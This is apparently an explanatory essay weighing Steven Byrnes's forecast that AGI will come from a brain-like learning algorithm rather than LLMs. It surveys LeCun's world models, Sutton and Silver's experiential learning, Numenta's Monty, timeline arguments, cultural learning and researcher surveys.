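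By Byrnes's criterion, LLMs have become somewhat more brain-like, mainly through planning and learning from reward. His broad definition of "LLM" makes it clearer what would prove him wrong. If an LLM with notes, tools and more reinforcement learning passed his company test, he would have been wrong about what LLMs can do, and he couldn't fairly call the result convergence on the brain. He would have been right if the system that passed had learned mainly from its own experience, with lasting changes to its connections and little imitation of human text.

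A system that starts as an LLM and then learns continuously on the job would be hard to classify as brain-like or not. A reader who had built models of the basal ganglia expected something like this. He thought the cortex and the transformer both build predictive models of the world, but that LLMs lack the deeper structures that put such a model to use. Byrnes instead thinks the crucial ingredient is in the cortex. If that reader is right, AGI could share several ingredients with the brain and still get most of its knowledge in a way no brain does. Calling such a system brain-like would make the forecast true but much less interesting.

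### LeCun's world models

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, also thinks larger LLMs will not achieve human-level intelligence. In 2022 he proposed a design with separate parts for perception, memory, predicting the results of actions, choosing actions and judging how good a situation is. Engineers would build in some basic drives, which he compared to the work of the amygdala, and a critic would learn to predict how well they would be satisfied. The design is close to Byrnes's division of the brain into a learning system and innate circuits, and it meets Byrnes's actor-critic criterion.

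LeCun's method for learning the predictive part is called JEPA, for "joint embedding predictive architecture". An ordinary video model has to predict every pixel, including details that nobody could foresee, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. JEPA converts the video into a more abstract summary and predicts only that, so it can leave out such details.

The best-known result is V-JEPA 2, which Meta published in 2025. Researchers trained it on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. To move an object, the system receives a picture of the goal, predicts the results of different movements and chooses the one that should bring it closest to the goal. Meta reported success rates of 65% to 80% at picking up and placing unfamiliar objects in new surroundings. That is a real achievement with so little robot data, but the task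 is much simpler than planning a business. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion and does not plan to earn revenue yet.

Other companies use "world model" for systems that generate video or interactive scenes. Google's Genie 3 produces realistic places that a user can walk around in, but only for a few minutes and with few possible actions. Oliver Cameron, who runs a start-up called Odyssey, told the newsletter that today's general-purpose world models are roughly as advanced as language models were at the time of GPT-2. They will also need far more data, so companies are paying people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry. This need for data is hard to reconcile with the idea that a better method would learn from little experience.

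### Learning from experience

Richard Sutton, who co-developed temporal-difference learning, and David Silver, who led the AlphaZero project, want AI to learn mainly from its own actions and their consequences. They borrow the ideas of reward, trial and error, and lifelong learning from animal learning, but do not try to copy the brain's layout.

Silver left DeepMind and raised over $1 billion in April 2026 for a start-up called Ineffable Intelligence, which has no product. His earlier work shows both the strength of reinforcement learning and the difficulty of starting it from nothing. AlphaZero started with only the rules of each game, which gave it a perfect simulator and a clear definition of winning. His team's later mathematics system, AlphaProof, solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It relied on reinforcement learning to improve, but it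 started from a trained language model, so it did not learn mathematics from nothing.

In a 2025 DeepMind study that Silver also worked on, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues had a computer search for a reinforcement learning rule by testing candidates on many simulated agents. The resulting rule beat all existing hand-designed rules on a standard set of Atari games. Like temporal-difference learning, it updates predictions using later predictions. It also has the agent predict quantities that no researcher had defined and that differ from the standard theory's estimates of future reward. The study bears directly on whether learning has one natural solution, because the search rediscovered an important principle but combined it with something new. However, the search began with an agent built from neural networks, so it could not have found a completely different kind of learner.

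Sutton has concentrated on learning that never stops. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained ordinary networks on a long series of picture-sorting tasks. Accuracy was as high as 89% on early tasks but fell to 77% by the 2,000th, about the level of a much simpler network. The networks had gradually lost their ability to learn, which the researchers prevented by continually resetting a few of the least useful units. The brain also keeps learning for decades, but nobody has shown that it uses this method.

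### The Thousand Brains Project

Hawkins's Thousand Brains Project, a non-profit that grew out of Numenta, copies the brain most closely. Its open-source program, Monty, is named after Vernon Mountcastle and is made of similar modules modelled on cortical columns. Each module explores an object through a small touch or vision sensor, as a person might explore a cup with one fingertip. It records what the sensor detects at each location, using a coordinate system inspired by grid cells. Several modules can then vote on what the object is, which speeds up recognition.

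In 2025 Niels Leadholm and colleagues tested Monty on simulated versions of 77 household objects. It learned to recognise the objects and their orientation from few examples, and it could add new ones without forgetting the old. It also needed much less computation to learn than the deep networks they compared it with. Byrnes expects these advantages from a brain-like algorithm. But Monty doesn't use language or make long plans, and people have built many systems that learn efficiently in a narrow area. Even if Monty works well, that won't show that the cortex uses the same method, because Monty's designers had to guess what a column does.

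None of these programmes has produced a system that rivals LLMs across a wide range of work. That fits Byrnes's forecast, since he expects the right approach to look unimpressive until shortly before it succeeds, but the same would be true if none of them ever succeeded. The programmes also disagree about what to copy. LeCun emphasises prediction, Sutton and Silver emphasise reward, and Hawkins emphasises the repeated circuit. Byrnes thinks a brain-like AGI needs all three, so he could see the programmes as working on parts of one solution, though they might equally be working towards different ones.

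### Why nobody has found it yet

One objection to the idea that a much better kind of AI is possible is that, given the money at stake, someone should perhaps have discovered it already. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely appear suddenly when people could have invented them years earlier, but he cites wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, less confidently, nuclear chain reactions as examples. Similarly, mathematicians have long had a million-dollar reason to prove the Riemann hypothesis, yet the proof may not be complicated once someone finds it.

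These examples show that a simple idea can stay undiscovered, but not that any particular idea exists. Suitcase makers didn't spend billions of dollars a year looking for a better way to move luggage. Byrnes's strongest reply is that the cortex works and nobody can yet build anything that learns as it does, which shows that there is something to discover. It is less certain that it would outperform existing methods, particularly on chips very different from neurons. The objection will get stronger if well-funded groups such as AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence search for ten years without success.

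Cannell, unlike Byrnes, expects the missing ideas to come soon after enough groups can afford the hardware. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* estimated that a human lifetime of computation takes about 3 × 10²³ operations, which cost roughly $200,000 in 2025 and would cost $30,000 in 2030. If that estimate of the brain's computation is right, thousands of groups can already run the necessary experiments, and on Cannell's view the ideas should follow soon. The commenter gave about a 20% chance of AGI within a decade even if progress on LLMs stalled. Another reader saw no good reason to expect a breakthrough on that schedule, since neuroscientists have long been looking for the brain's method.

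Byrnes's range of 5 to 25 years allows for the possibility that ideas are scarce. Events since 2022 don't clearly support either man's view. Computing became much cheaper, and researchers quickly found ways to use it, but they mostly used it to improve LLMs.

### Which kind of AI gets there first

Byrnes answers the objection that LLMs will reach AGI first by arguing that they can't reach it at all. Other researchers are less sure. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, gives about a 50% chance that AGI still needs one or two big ideas. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, who co-invented the transformer, to study new architectures. The newsletter Transformer nonetheless considers it increasingly likely that LLMs will reach some threshold of general intelligence before another approach can catch up.

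In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), Scott Alexander argues that whether AGI needs a new paradigm may hardly affect when it arrives. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it is likely to continue. If the last breakthrough was nine years ago, the chance of waiting at least s more years for the next one is 9/(9 + s). That gives a 25% chance of a breakthrough within three years and a 50% chance within nine. For a breakthrough as large as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance is 25% within about 5 years and 50% within about 16.

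The result of Alexander's method depends on what counts as the last comparable breakthrough. Byrnes expects a very different learning algorithm, so the last comparable breakthrough may be backpropagation, which became widely known in 1986 and which today's systems still use. Counting from 1986 gives a 25% chance of another such breakthrough within about 13 years and a 50% chance within 40. This is a reason to take short timelines seriously, but it isn't enough to tell whether timelines are short or long.

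He also expects the leading companies to look seriously for a new approach only if scaling stalls, and then to continue from wherever LLMs stopped. A reader of Astral Codex Ten replied that continual learning requires an architecture that today's LLMs don't have. If so, companies might have to redo much of their work. Byrnes likewise expects the new kind of AI to come from people experimenting with small models, who would not need the companies' data centres.

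LLMs might also invent their own replacement. *beliefs and position mid 2026* (2026), a forum post, expresses doubt that transformers will become transformative AI but predicts that they will speed up the discovery of a better architecture, within 2 to 10 years. Byrnes thinks people will do most of this research, because he considers LLMs worse than humans at it. He adds that it makes little difference to him who finds the new algorithm, since the safety problems would be the same.

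Automating AI research could affect whether AGI's learning algorithm resembles the brain's. Human researchers who are stuck can look to neuroscience for ideas, and many do. Automated researchers could instead test huge numbers of designs and keep whatever works on the available chips. If they still arrived at the brain's method, that would be strong evidence for the Unique Solution view. They would also be more likely than people to find a good alternative if one exists.

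### How quickly it would improve

Byrnes's third forecast is still untested because the new kind of AI doesn't yet exist. His main argument is that LLMs get useful abilities early by copying people, while a brain-like system has to build up its understanding from nothing, so most of the work comes before it is useful at all. Once it can reach human level, more neurons, higher speed and cooperation between copies should take it further. If researchers got stuck on a detail, they could consult about 100,000 papers on how the brain does it.

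Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, doubts that the transition would be so abrupt. He thinks the first versions would probably be inefficient and run on very large clusters, and that people could combine them with LLMs. He expects someone to automate much of AI research with a far bigger machine more than a year before anyone trains a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. He estimates that even in Go, it took 30 to 300 times as much computation to get from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one.

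Another commenter argued that because natural selection works through small changes that are each useful, the brain's algorithm may consist of 20 or so separate innovations. Researchers might find a few, build a weak or very expensive AGI, and then need years to find the rest. Someone else pointed out that copying a finished machine is different from developing it. If an engineer copies a modern steam engine one piece at a time, it may not run until the last piece is in place. Byrnes agrees that there may be many parts, but says a system without the essential ones would be no better than an LLM, so few people would notice it.

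The steam-engine reply works only if researchers copy the brain piece by piece. If they reinvent its methods independently, which Byrnes also considers possible, they are more likely to keep whichever parts already help. Companies have done this with LLMs, adding recurrence, memory and reinforcement learning as soon as each proved useful.

### What culture contributes

Byrnes regards the cortex's learning algorithm as the "secret sauce" of human intelligence. He points out that one brain design invented farming, science and rockets without any modification. But for nearly 300,000 years, about 96% of the time that people with roughly modern anatomy have existed, the algorithm produced no agriculture, writing or science. Later generations achieved much more because they could build on what earlier ones had learned.

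In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave a large set of tests to two-year-old children, chimpanzees and orangutans. The children were no better than the chimpanzees at tasks about space, quantity and cause, but much better at learning from others and understanding what they were trying to communicate. A special talent for learning from other people may therefore explain much of the difference between adult humans and other apes.

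Byrnes replies that people can create culture as well as absorb it. In the 1980s, deaf children at schools in Nicaragua developed a new sign language with a grammar that nobody had taught them. He says an LLM trained without any grammatical language would not invent one. A reader mentioned a 2017 experiment by Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel, in which simulated agents that had to cooperate developed a simple shared code. The code was far more basic than a human language, and the agents were not LLMs, but the result suggests that the need to communicate is part of the explanation. The Nicaraguan children also needed a community, since deaf children who grow up without other signers usually invent only simpler gesture systems.

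An AGI would not have to repeat all of human history, since it could read. The harder question for Byrnes is how much human ability depends on the brain's algorithm and how much on the culture it learns from. LLMs absorb culture by a method quite unlike a child's and can already do a lot, which suggests that other algorithms can use the same material. But Byrnes thinks imitation stops working near the limits of existing human knowledge. Marblestone suggests that people may not be better at learning in general, only at learning what matters in a human world. If he is right, copying the brain would give an AI some biases it doesn't need for work such as predicting how proteins fold.

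### What researchers expect

Most AI researchers surveyed doubt that scaling alone will be enough to produce AGI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published the best-known result in March 2025. Of 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI.

In 2022, researchers had been even more sceptical about a related question. Julian Michael and colleagues asked 480 people who worked on language technology whether larger versions of existing methods could solve practically any important problem in their field. Only 17% thought so, though the respondents expected 47% of their colleagues to agree. ChatGPT appeared a few months later, and LLMs soon took over most of the tasks the field had worked on. This is a reason not to rely too heavily on the later survey, though it doesn't prove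 the 17% right, since developers also improved the methods.

Also, people who doubt that scaling is enough don't necessarily agree with Byrnes. The 76% could include people who expect AGI to need better memory, hand-written logical rules, experience in a robot body or several of these. The start-up Unreasonable Labs, for example, is combining LLMs with the kind of symbolic reasoning that dominated AI research in the 1970s. Respondents weren't asked whether the missing ingredient would come from the brain, or whether there was only one.
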